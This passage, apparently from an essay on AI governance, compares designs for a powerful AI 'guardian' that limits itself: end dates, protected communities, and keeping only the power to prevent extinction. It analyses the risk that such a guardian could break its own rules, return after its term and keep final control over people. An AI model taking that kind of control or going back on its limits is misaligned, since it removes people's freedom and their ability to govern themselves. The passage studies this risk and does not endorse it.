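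| End date | Some, since losses have less time to build up | Little | Good until the handover, none after it | Some, since fewer generations pass |
| Human power as the goal | Little, unless the guardian expects to fail | Little | Little, unless it expects to become corrupt | Unclear, since it depends on who counts as human |
| Protected communities | Good inside them, little outside | Good inside them, little outside | Little, since the guardian protects them | Good while enough people stay or join |

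Some of the designs would work well together. Background rules could apply everywhere, with protected communities for people who wanted even less help. These two designs would address most of what the table lists, but not change in the guardians. An end date would help with that, but it fits badly with a guardian devoted to human power, which would tend to see its departure as a permanent loss for the people it serves.

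In all four designs the guardian could probably come back. It could break its own rules, return after its term or enter the valley, so it would still have final control. Pettit would say that people were still unfree, even if the guardian stayed away for ten thousand years.

People might also take less care if they expected the guardian to return and rescue them, even if it had promised not to. Yudkowsky notes that pretending help won't come didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank. A guardian that cares about people would find it even harder to convince them. It could make the promise believable by destroying its own machines, but then it couldn't stop the virus or the rival superintelligence.

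A guardian could keep only the power to prevent extinction and give up the means to do anything else. It might keep its vaccine stockpiles and continue monitoring dangerous laboratories, but dismantle the robots that could police a city or run a court. People would then have final control over their schools, laws and taxes, though not over their survival. This seems the most promising compromise, but a system able to find and stop every dangerous laboratory would be powerful enough to do much more than prevent extinction.

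Unused powers sometimes disappear. British monarchs can legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since 1708, and hardly anyone now thinks the monarch controls legislation. That power faded because Parliament became strong enough to defeat a monarch who tried to use it. A guardian's power to return would not fade through disuse alone. Even if the guardian had been gone for three centuries, people would be no better able to resist its return unless they had used the time to catch up.
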